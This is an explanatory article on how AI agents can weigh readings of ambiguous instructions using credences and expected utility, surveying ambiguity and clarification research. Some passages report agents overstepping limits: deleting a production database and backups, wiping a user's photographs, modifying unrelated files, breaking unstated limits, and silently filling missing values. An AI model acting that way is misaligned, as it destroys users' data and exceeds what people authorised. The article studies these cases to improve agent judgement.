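# How an AI agent should act on an instruction with many possible readings

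## The choice an ambiguous instruction poses

An AI agent is a program that can use software tools to run code, move files and send messages, as well as write text. Most agents today run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. People direct agents in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that doesn't specify a budget, a departure time or whether the traveller would accept a layover. No matter how capable the agent is, it can't work out these details from the words alone.

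An instruction is *underspecified* if it leaves out details that the right action depends on. An agent that receives one can act on its best guess, spread its work over several guesses, or ask the person. A wrong guess wastes work and may do damage, while a question takes time from someone who delegated the task to save time. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to weigh these drawbacks against each other, and a growing number of experiments test how language models handle the same problem.

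### The shared folder

Suppose someone on a team tells an agent, "Clean up the old reports in the shared folder." The person may want the agent to move the reports to an archive (A), tidy their names and formatting without moving them (B), or delete them (C). Each of these is a *reading*, one thing the person may have meant by the instruction.

Tidying a cluttered desktop is an everyday task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests it as a use for its agent Cowork and treats rules about what to keep, archive or delete as optional context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a similar example in which a user asks for a desktop clean-up and the assistant deletes all the files.

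A *credence* is the probability that the agent assigns to a reading. Here the agent gives A a credence of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. These add up to 1, which assumes that the right reading is among the three. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is if a given reading is right. The table gives a utility for each action under each reading.

| Action | If A is right: archive (credence 0.6) | If B is right: tidy (credence 0.3) | If C is right: delete (credence 0.1) |
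|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the reports | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Tidy names and formatting | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Delete the reports | −100 | −100 | 10 |

The numbers are made up, but they reflect the situation. An action scores 10 when it does what the person wanted. Archiving scores 6 if the person wanted the reports gone, because the folder is clear and someone can empty the archive later. It scores 0 if the person wanted tidier files, because the files have moved but still have the same untidy names. Deleting scores −100 if the person wanted to keep the reports in any form. Only the relative size of the scores matters, so doubling every number in the table would not change which of these actions the agent chooses.

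*Expected utility* combines credences with utilities. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility under each reading by its credence in that reading, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ credence(reading) × utility(action, reading)

For tidying, the sum is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 3. This is the average utility tidying would yield over many instructions like this one if the agent's credences were accurate, with 10 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues write the same sum with b(θ) for the credence in a possible user intent θ and U(θ, a) for the utility of an action a. In their scheme, an agent that has finished asking questions takes the action with the highest sum.

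In the sum, the likelihood of a reading is separate from how much is at stake if it is correct. C has the lowest credence in the table, but the row for deletion has the largest numbers. Experiments by Dong and colleagues also separate the two. They gave an agent 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, so the same degree of doubt would justify more questions about the patient than about the animal.

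### What the agent can do

Dong and colleagues say the agent chooses at each turn between clarifying and committing. *Committing* means putting all effort into one course of action without asking, such as archiving every old report. Clarifying means asking the user a *clarifying question*, one whose answer changes the credences. "Do you want to keep copies?" is an example because a yes rules out C. Whether the question is worth the interruption depends on how much the answer is likely to improve the action that follows.

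There are also options between these two. An agent can *divide its effort* among several readings, for example by archiving the reports in some subfolders and tidying those in others. One proposal is to divide the effort in proportion to the agent's credence in each reading. Or the agent can *cover* several readings with a single result or a small set of results, for example by giving the reports consistent names and then moving them to a clearly labelled archive inside the same folder. Dividing gives everyone part of what they wanted. Covering may do better if one piece of work serves several purposes. The 6 in the table is a small example, because archiving partly satisfies a person who wanted deletion.

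In practice, an agent can combine guessing with asking. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants its models to give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state their assumptions and ask questions when appropriate. In one of its examples, a user tells the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to archive the emails instead and to show the list of newsletters first, then asks whether that sounds good. The user explicitly asked for deletion, so the caution comes more from the risk of an irreversible mistake than from doubt about what "delete" meant.

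An agent can also commit to one reading without noticing that there were others. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts their responses to underspecified queries into three kinds: asking the user, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. The last two both commit the agent to a reading, but a stated assumption gives the user something to correct. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses the term "safety-by-luck" for cases in which a model missed the ambiguity in a verb such as "finalize" and happened to act on the less risky meaning. In a test that scored only the outcome, these cases would pass as good judgement.

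### Ambiguous wording, missing details and unstated limits

"Clean up" is ambiguous because the phrase has several senses. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, describes such requests as having several valid interpretations, each leading to a different but potentially complete answer. Archiving, tidying and deleting would each complete the job. It can also be unclear what a word refers to. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) groups ambiguous words and ambiguous references together, and separates both from expressions that lack a component a listener would normally expect.

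The instruction about the shared folder also has missing details. It doesn't specify how old a report must be to count as old, or where the archive is. *LHAW* reserves the word "underspecification" for gaps where the agent cannot succeed until it obtains the missing information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any instruction that leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. Some missing details are easy to list in a table of readings, such as whether the person may have meant "older than one year" or "older than five years". With a missing password, the agent has no sensible list of candidates to weigh, so it must look for the password or ask. Models sometimes fill a gap without comment. In one *AgentAbstain* case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied "2020" for a missing value and gave no sign that it had made a choice.

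Unstated limits are restrictions the person takes for granted. For example, the auditors may need last year's reports to stay where they are. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent must infer the boundary from context and can finish the task while taking steps nobody authorized. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents working on file-management tasks modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases.

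Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how well agents keep to limits that are stated clearly, stated ambiguously or left out. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, plus six versions in which the goal, the context or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), attempted every version three times. The agents kept within the limits in 98.7% of runs with complete information, 46.6% when the limits were ambiguous and 4.7% when they were left out. When the limits were left out, the agents completed the work about as often as with complete information (77.5% of runs against 77.0%), but every completed run broke a limit.

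Part of that collapse has little to do with judgement. The evaluators enforced limits that the agents had never received, in environments that offered tools for overstepping them, and an attentive person might have missed some of those limits too. The 98.7% is more informative because it rules out the explanation that the agents simply ignore rules. When the goal was missing instead, completion fell to 13.8% while compliance stayed above 92%. An unstated limit is therefore harder to notice from outside than a missing goal, because the work looks done.

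Choosing the wrong reading of an ambiguous instruction differs from disobeying a clear one. If the user had written "move reports older than two years to the archive and delete nothing", an agent that deleted them would have broken a plain rule, and weighing possible readings more carefully would not have prevented it. Ji and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their work with τ-bench, an earlier test of whether agents follow a stated policy. *ContextCov* (2026), which looks at the written rules that software projects give to coding agents, finds that models break these rules either because they fail to attend to the relevant one or because they put finishing the task or copying nearby code ahead of following it.

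Botched execution is a different problem from misreading an instruction, though the two can look much the same in a headline. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* reports that a developer, Nick Davidov, asked Claude Cowork to organize a desktop and lost 15 years of family photographs, which he later recovered from a backup. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* adds that Davidov had also asked it to delete temporary Office files. By the agent's own account, its script ran a delete command on the photo directory, which it had mistaken for a separate, empty folder. The mistake did not come from reading "organize" as "delete the photographs", so asking Davidov what he meant by the word would not have prevented it.

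### Why hours without supervision change the problem

A chatbot that misreads a request usually does little harm. If a user asks it to clean up a paragraph and gets a rewrite instead of a spell-check, the original is still there and the user can ask again. An agent, however, works directly on the original. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists poor results, wasted computation and safety risks from misused tools among the consequences of an unwarranted assumption. These problems tend to grow the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, because later steps build on it.

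AI agents have been working for longer without interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its programming agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds at a stretch. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (November 2026) describes agents that automate tasks lasting days or weeks. Newer users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%, although the experienced users also interrupt it more often.

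Most agent actions are still harmless. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible and that 73% involved a human in some way. But the rare exceptions can do serious damage. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, as Ji and colleagues recount it, an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. The instruction did not enforce that boundary, and the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on it. When no one approves individual steps, the agent's own judgement is the only check left before an irreversible action.

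Questions also cause longer delays when the user is away. If the person has gone home, a question about the shared folder may hold up the work until morning. OpenAI's approach is to settle the important uncertainties beforehand by agreeing on a scope, which sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. No scope can cover everything, and OpenAI still expects agents to fill in details on their own while keeping real-world side effects under control.

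The agent must list the possible readings and give each a credence before it can calculate anything. Then it can find the best way to act without asking, which might be to commit to one reading, divide its effort or cover several readings, and check how bad the result would be if an unlikely reading turned out to be right. Only then should it decide whether to ask a question, because the value of an answer is how much it improves on acting at once. Experiments are needed to show whether language models decide in anything like this way, and whether training can bring them closer to it.

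## Listing the plausible readings and weighing them

The credences for the shared folder were 0.6 for archiving, 0.3 for tidying and 0.1 for deleting. Each comes from two simpler judgements: how likely the person was to want this before saying anything, and how likely someone who wanted it would be to use these words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

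credence(reading) ∝ prior(reading) × chance of these words(reading)

The *prior* is the probability of a reading before the agent sees the instruction. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies the two numbers for each reading, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the credences add up to 1.

### What the person could have said instead

Researchers use the same formula to model how people understand each other. In the *rational speech act* framework, a listener considers why the speaker chose these words over the alternatives. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives the example of a speaker who has one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. Someone who means the blue circle could say "circle", which fits nothing else, or "blue", which leaves a 50%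 chance of confusion. The model speaker chooses words in proportion to how likely each is to be understood, so it says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. When it means the blue square, it says "blue" half the time and "square" half the time, because each word fits two objects.

If all the objects were equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should favour the blue square over the blue circle by 1/2 to 1/3, or 0.6 to 0.4. Both objects are blue, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". A strong enough prior can outweigh this. If the blue circle had been twice as likely as the blue square beforehand, it would be the more likely reading, by 0.57 to 0.43.

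The same calculation gives the credences for the shared folder:

| Reading | Prior | Chance of saying "clean up" | Product | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: archive | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| B: tidy | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| C: delete | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The priors reflect what the agent knows about the team and the folder. Tidying and deleting have equal priors, but the table is based on the assumption that most people who wanted deletion would have said "delete", because the word is short and exact. The chances in the third column don't need to add up to 1, because each describes a different hypothetical person.

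Context changes the result by changing the priors. Suppose the agent finds a warning that the drive is nearly full, and its priors change to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The products are then 0.18, 0.12 and 0.10, and the credence in deletion rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The result also depends on how carefully the person chose their words. If they were typing in a hurry and would have said "clean up" whatever they wanted, the words carry no information and the credences equal the priors.

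What a person leaves unsaid can also be evidence of what they want. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and clear instructions for a kitchen robot. They don't expect the robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, since a person who wanted them unwashed would have mentioned it. They do expect it to ask which of two mugs to use for the coffee, because a person who prefers either one might just say "a mug". In terms of the formula, silence is unlikely given an unusual wish but not given an ordinary preference.

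Some systems do this calculation explicitly. CLIPS, the system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), infers a person's goal from both their instructions and their actions, using a language model to estimate how likely someone with each goal would be to say those words. In a grid of locked doors and a simulated household, it identified goals much more accurately than GPT-4V or a system that followed instructions literally. However, these are small worlds, and in an office folder even listing the possible goals is difficult.

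### From thousands of readings to a few

"Clean up the old reports" has far more than three readings if the missing details are counted. Suppose there are three possible actions, six cut-off ages for "old", four dates to measure age from (creation, last edit, last opening or the date in the title), five definitions of "report" and four choices of which subfolders to include. That makes 3 × 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 1,440 readings, but many of them would have the agent do the same thing. If the folder holds thirty reports from 2019 and five from last week, and every combination of details picks out the same thirty, the agent only has to weigh the three actions.

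Research on database questions gives an idea of how often the choice of reading changes the result. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, studied language models that turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. One of their examples asks for the average rental price per day of a set of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. They took 664 questions with this kind of ambiguity from BIRD, a standard benchmark, and ran both versions of each query. On the data at hand, the two versions gave different answers in only 156 cases (23%). When the answers did differ, the gap could be very large. One question about bank accounts had the answer 2,260 or 55, depending on whether the query counted each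 account only once.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) states the merging rule formally. It defines a clarification as a rewording that has exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. Clarifications with the same answer count as one, so a short list of distinct answers can stand in for all the wordings that lead to them. For an agent that moves files, the action takes the place of the answer.

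When the agent merges readings, it adds their credences. The utilities may differ between readings even if the best action is the same. For example, the 0.6 for archiving might consist of 0.5 for a person who just wants a clear folder and 0.1 for one whose auditors will need the files. Deletion might score −80 in the first case and −200 in the second. The credence-weighted average is (0.5 × −80 + 0.1 × −200) / 0.6 = −100, which is the figure in the payoff table. If the agent averages the utilities of every action this way, merging leaves the expected utilities unchanged.

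Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue for grouping readings by meaning rather than by answer. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the two measures could give different answers to a follow-up question. Likewise, the cut-off age makes no difference to the folder today, but it will if the person says "do the same again" next year. An agent can handle this by noting which readings it merged. They also object that a model may give the same answer to two different readings only because it doesn't know enough to tell them apart. This is a serious problem when a model answers from memory, but it matters less when the agent can check which files each reading would affect.

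### Getting the list from a language model

Giving a current model the same instruction many times and collecting the different responses is a poor way to find the plausible readings. Xu and colleagues drew five queries for each of 55 questions with two valid readings, and no model produced both readings for more than 14 of the questions. When the prompt instead asked for assumptions and alternatives, a single response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 contained both readings for 34 of the questions.

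*Instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is part of the explanation. *Sample What You Say* (2026) recounts work by Jang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models collapsed to one answer when asked for a random draw from a distribution. The collapse grew with each stage of training, yet the same models could describe the distribution correctly in one response. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) points out that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, does not fix this because it only resamples a distribution that has already collapsed.

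*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models preserved more of the uncertainty before instruction tuning, and most leaned strongly towards a single reading after it. Twenty identical responses to an instruction may therefore reflect the model's training more than the instruction's clarity.

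Asking for the whole list in one response works better. Tang and colleagues found that this works very well with larger models. For smaller models, which invent more false alternatives, they add a check. The model proposes answers, writes a clarification that should lead to each one, and answers each clarification several times. An answer stays on the list only if the model reliably returns to it. This removes many false alternatives and usually loses few real ones, although a factual error that the model consistently repeats will pass the check.

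If an agent leaves a reading off its list, no check can recover it. Tang and colleagues distinguish the readings that exist from those a particular model can produce. When asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a model with information about both films can offer Sterling Holloway for the 1967 version and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model with information about only the later film can offer only Johansson. Tang and colleagues found that larger models produced more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

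### Weights, and readings too dangerous to drop

If an agent gives every reading on its list the same weight, its credences depend on how finely the list divides the possibilities. With archive, tidy and delete as the three entries, deletion gets 1/3. If the agent lists four possible archive locations separately, there are six entries and deletion gets 1/6, even though the agent has learned nothing more about the person.

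Counting how often a model suggests each reading has a similar flaw, because a model may phrase one idea five ways and another only once. Nahum and colleagues first merge the rewordings, then weight each group by its share of the suggestions. These weights can still be misleading. For the question "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", a model may suggest the American, Canadian and Australian notes once each, although most people who ask probably mean the American one. As an optional last step, Nahum and colleagues show a model the complete list and ask how likely each reading is.

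That step made little difference to their average results, but they were testing only whether a question was ambiguous. The weights matter more when an agent has to choose an action. Whether the deletion reading has a credence of 0.1 or 0.33 may not matter much for detecting ambiguity, since both indicate some doubt, but it does matter for deciding what to do with the files.

Sampling is also likely to miss rare readings. If a reading has a 1% chance of appearing in each response, twenty independent responses will miss it 82% of the time. Missing it is often harmless, but suppose there is a 1% chance that the reports are under a legal hold and that moving them would score −1,000. That possibility alone lowers the expected utility of archiving by 10 points, as much as a complete success is worth in the payoff table. An agent should therefore multiply credence by stakes when deciding which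 readings to drop. It can also look for missed readings by starting from the action it is about to take and asking what the person could have meant that would make that action a disaster.

An agent that doesn't search for other plausible readings may never consider the harmless one. In two of the *AgentAbstain* cases, agents took an ambiguous destructive verb literally and acted on it, with no safety check to stop them.

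The list should also leave room for readings that nobody thought of. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the term "unexpressed mass" for the probability that a model places outside the listed meanings. Rescaling the listed credences to add up to 1 hides this probability. For the shared folder, an agent might keep 0.1 for "something else" and scale the others down to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The agent can't plan in detail for an unknown reading, but a high credence in "something else" is a reason to look for more readings before acting.

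### How well models notice ambiguity

Results vary with the type of ambiguity and with how researchers ask the question. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten models to judge whether each of 1,000 factual questions was ambiguous. Most caught a good share of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%, but also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, judging roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

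Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more likely to call a question clear, whether or not it was. Su and Cardie suspect that the passages act as a cue that the question has an answer. An agent with a folder full of files may similarly treat an instruction as clear because it found something that fits, even though that doesn't rule out other readings.

Compared with people, the models also attributed ambiguity too often to names shared by several people or things, and too rarely to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a battle. This weakness matters for an agent because instructions often leave open how much to change. However, the models in this study are old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

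Newer models do well when they are told what to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, could find ambiguities planted in business tasks. They were nearly perfect at finding imprecise definitions and inconsistent facts, but their results diverged on other types. The prompt described the possible types and told the models to name exactly three, and real instructions don't provide that help.

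Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled test on two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They wrote 204 sets of three database requests. The requests in each set were identical except that one specified the first reading, another specified the second, and the third left the choice open. The researchers prompted the models to state any important assumption and to supply queries for other supported readings.

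Counting only the sets in which a model answered both specific requests correctly, Sonnet returned both readings of the open request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Across all the sets, the models mentioned that there was a choice in 38–70% of cases. They almost never mentioned one when the wording made the intended reading clear. Su and Cardie, by contrast, found false alarms, but the tasks were quite different, since Su and Cardie asked for a verdict on each question, while Xu and colleagues asked for an answer and looked at what came with it.

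When a model left out a reading, it could still compute it correctly on request in 72–94% of cases. Models did worst on choices that the wording doesn't hint at, such as what to do when several rows tie for first place. No model returned both readings in more than one of the sets about ties. In the shared folder, a similar choice might be whether to archive older versions of a report.

In Xu and colleagues' method, one call to the model lists the readings if the request leaves a choice open, and a separate call then answers each reading. Compared with giving a single answer, this added 29 to 63 percentage points to the share of open requests that had every reading answered, with no loss of precision on clear requests. An agent can do the equivalent by writing out the list of readings before it plans any action.

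Training can encourage the same habit. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to respond with a list of readings and an answer to each. They rewarded the models for covering the valid answers when the request was ambiguous and for avoiding spurious alternatives when it was clear. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the baseline methods did.

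Automatic scores for ambiguity are still weak. Nahum and colleagues measured how well such scores separate ambiguous inputs from clear ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their best method, which doesn't generate answers, averaged 63 across questions about facts, images and databases, compared with 61 for the best method that does. Its main benefit was that leaving out the answers cut the amount of generated text by a factor of between 4 and 26. Merging duplicate clarifications made a clear difference in some cases. With GPT-OSS-120B and ambiguous database questions, the raw number of suggested clarifications scored 47, slightly worse than chance, but merging the duplicates and measuring the spread over what remained raised the score to 63.

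### Whether the credences can be trusted

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines predictions as *calibrated* if a fraction p of those made with confidence p are correct. If an agent's credences are calibrated, the person will have meant deletion in about one in ten of the cases where the agent gives that reading a credence of 0.1. An agent could take its credences from the probabilities a model computes while producing text, from confidence levels the model writes out as numbers, or from how the model's responses vary.

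The computed probabilities come from *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text. Ivanova and colleagues tested whether these probabilities could be used to detect ambiguous kitchen instructions. Two of the methods they compared, KnowNo and LAP, use the probabilities to build a set of candidate actions that should contain the right one with a chosen level of reliability. The robot acts if the set has one member and asks for help if it has more. A good method would produce larger sets for ambiguous instructions than for clear ones.

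In practice the sets were usually about the same size for both. Where the instruction left open which object to use, the average overlap between a method's set and the correct set of candidates stayed below 20%. A much cruder method, which had the model label its best guess "certain" or "uncertain", identified what the user wanted more accurately in most cases. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that logits are probably an inadequate measure of uncertainty. They suggest that the models, especially the GPT models, score their first choice so far above the others that the set rarely includes a second. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so the exact figures are out of date, but later findings about collapse after instruction tuning are consistent with their results.

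The probabilities a model states are an imperfect guide to what a person meant. *Verbalized sampling*, a method from Zhang and colleagues, asks a model for several answers at once with a probability for each. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which describes the method, notes that the confidence models express in words is often too high. It also notes that the method's developers compared the stated probabilities with how often each answer, such as the name of a US state, occurs in a body of text. How often an answer occurs in text can differ from the probability that a particular person meant it. For example, "clean up" might mean deletion in 30% of its uses on the internet but almost never in an office that has to keep its records.

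Varied responses are also hard to interpret, because a model may give different answers when a question has several right ones or when it lacks the information to answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the distribution of a model's answers cannot by itself distinguish these cases. In their experiments, standard methods for estimating a model's lack of knowledge fell to nearly random performance on questions that have several valid answers however clearly they are worded, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. An agent that treats varied responses as a sign of unclear wording has the same problem, and may ask the user about something it should have looked up.

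One way around this is to simulate the user. Intent-Sim, a method from Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* (2025), simulates several exchanges between a user and an assistant and measures how widely the user's intentions vary. In four of six combinations of model and task, it was the best of the methods they tried at predicting when clarification would help. Tang and colleagues later included it in a harder test, which counted a question as ambiguous only if the model could answer at least two of its readings. Most of the existing methods they tested did little better than random guessing.

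A more basic difficulty in checking credences over readings is that researchers rarely know what people meant. Datasets such as AmbiEnt (2023) list the readings of a sentence but not how often people intend each one. Zhang and Choi consider the true frequencies infeasible to collect, and these change with time, place and the individual. "She's from Boston" hardly ever refers to Boston, Georgia, but it might if the speaker lives near there. Zhang and Choi instead used annotators' answers to the original ambiguous questions as samples of what people tend to mean. An agent that works for the same team every day has a better source, because it can record which reading turned out to be right each time and adjust its priors.

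Until it has such a record, an agent can vary its credences and check whether the best action changes. In the shared folder example, archiving has the highest expected utility of the three actions whether its credence in the deletion reading is 0.1 or, with the drive nearly full, 0.25.

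## When to commit to a single course of action

If an agent's credences are 0.6 that the person meant archiving (A), 0.3 tidying (B) and 0.1 deleting (C), archiving the old reports has an expected utility of 6.6, compared with 3 for tidying and −89 for deleting. An agent that has to act without asking should therefore archive them all, even though it thinks there is a 40% chance that the person wanted something else. Uncertainty about what someone meant is not by itself a reason to spread effort across the possibilities.

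### Averaging the readings

Each of the three actions has a score under each reading. For each action, the agent can average these scores, weighting each by the agent's credence in that reading. This average is the action's expected utility, so the action with the highest average is always the best choice. An agent certain that the person had exactly these averaged preferences would make the same choice as one unsure between A, B and C.

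The same is true of plans with many steps, as Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). A *reward function* is a rule that scores an agent's behaviour, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy determines how often the agent can expect to be in each situation, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up the results gives the policy's value. Because the frequencies don't depend on which reward function is correct, averaging a policy's value over several reward functions gives the same number as valuing it once with their average. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues extended the proof in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) to environments with infinitely many states, as long as the total reward stays within some limit.

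An agent that instead tries to minimise its average shortfall from the best possible result will make the same choice. The best available score in the shared folder is 10 under every reading, so archiving falls short by 3.4 on average, tidying by 7 and deleting by 99.

The averaging result also implies that, when returns are constant, all effort should go to the action with the highest average. Suppose the folder has ten equal subfolders, each worth a tenth of the scores in the payoff table. Archiving a subfolder adds 0.66 on average, tidying it adds 0.3 and deleting it subtracts 8.9. Each subfolder that the agent tidies instead of archiving therefore lowers the total by 0.36. If it archives six, tidies three and deletes one to match its credences, the total is 3.96 + 0.9 − 8.9 = −4.04, compared with 6.6 for archiving all ten. If two actions tie for the highest average, any split between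 them is equally good. Diminishing returns can justify dividing effort, because the first hour spent on one reading may then be worth more than the tenth hour spent on another.

### Choosing a reading at random

An agent could also pick one reading at random, with chances equal to its credences. Suppose it succeeds if it picks the reading the person meant and fails otherwise. It picks A 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases. The other two readings contribute in the same way, so its success rate is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If it always picked A, it would succeed 60% of the time. Whenever it randomly picks B instead, it gives up a 60% chance of success for a 30% one.

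Psychologists call this strategy *probability matching*, and people sometimes use it in learning experiments. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (2022) gives the example of two buttons, one that wins on 70% of trials and one that wins on 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who divides their presses 70–30 wins only 58%.

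Choosing at random can't do better than always choosing the best action, because the expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, and an average can't be higher than its largest member. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard describes a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty intersection, who would like to save time but worries about a fine. On the standard Bayesian view, it makes sense to flip a coin only if stopping and driving on look equally attractive.

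Randomness can help when a second person is involved. *In Defense of Randomization* considers a decision-maker who relies on a sample that a researcher collects. The decision-maker does better by requiring a random sample than by letting the researcher choose what to include. This benefit is of little use to an agent with an unclear instruction, because a user who wants the job done has no reason to exploit a predictable interpretation.

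GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that varied behaviour is the rational response to uncertainty about rewards. They use a different measure of success from the averaging result, so the two conclusions don't necessarily conflict. In the main version of their method, a model produces several outputs, and each possible reward function counts only the output that scores highest under it.

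Suppose an agent produces two drafts and the person keeps whichever one fits. If the agent picks the reading for each draft independently, always picking A still succeeds 60% of the time. A formula derived by GX-Chen and colleagues gives a better mix: picking A two-thirds of the time, B one-third and C never raises the chance of at least one good draft to 70%. Randomizing helps because it sometimes makes the two drafts follow different readings. An agent that can plan the drafts together should write one for A and one for B, which succeeds 90% of the time.

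One of their experiments also shows how averaging can fail in training. They trained a small model to output whole numbers under two opposed reward functions. The first gave +1 if every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if every number had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The second reversed the signs. The two cancelled out, so standard training taught the model nothing. With the new method, the model learned to produce both kinds of answer and was right about half the time on its first attempt. A model that always matched the prompt would have done equally well on one attempt, but a second attempt would not have helped it.

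### The likeliest reading and the best action

The action with the highest expected utility can differ from the one the most likely reading calls for. Suppose the agent has different evidence about the shared folder and assigns credences of 0.3 to archiving, 0.1 to tidying and 0.6 to deleting.

| Action | Expected utility with A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1 | Expected utility with A 0.3, B 0.1, C 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
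| Archive the reports | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Tidy names and formatting | 3 | 1 |
| Delete the reports | −89 | −34 |

Although deletion is now the most likely reading, deleting the reports is still the worst action. Archiving keeps its score because it loses 3 points under A and gains 3 under C, where it is a tolerable second best. Deletion would become the best action only if the agent's credence in C exceeded about 96%, however it divided the rest between A and B.

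Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is correct. One proposal, My Favorite Theory, is to follow the theory one finds most plausible. Another, My Favorite Option, is to choose the action most likely to be right. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) reject both and argue for weighing probabilities together with stakes.

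The two proposals can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in a reading that calls for deleting the reports and 0.3 in each of two readings that call for archiving them. Following the most likely reading means deleting the reports, while choosing the action most likely to be right means archiving them. But if the agent's credence in the deletion reading is 0.6, both proposals lead to deletion, because neither depends on how bad a mistake would be.

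Acting on the most likely reading is sometimes a safe shortcut. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square and 49.9% to the right, and it gets no feedback. It should go left and stay there. Going back and forth would earn some points whichever square is correct, but it would waste turns on the square in between. Armstrong points out that supporters of either square would accept this policy before learning which square the robot would consider more likely.

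The shortcut works here because the two goals are equally valuable, equally easy to achieve and completely separate. If one action serves both goals, the best choice can change. Armstrong adds squares that give a reward of 0.7 under one reading and 0.5 under the other. The robot then does best on one of these squares, where its average reward is about 0.6 per turn instead of 0.5, even though the square isn't the first choice under either reading.

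### Errors in the credences

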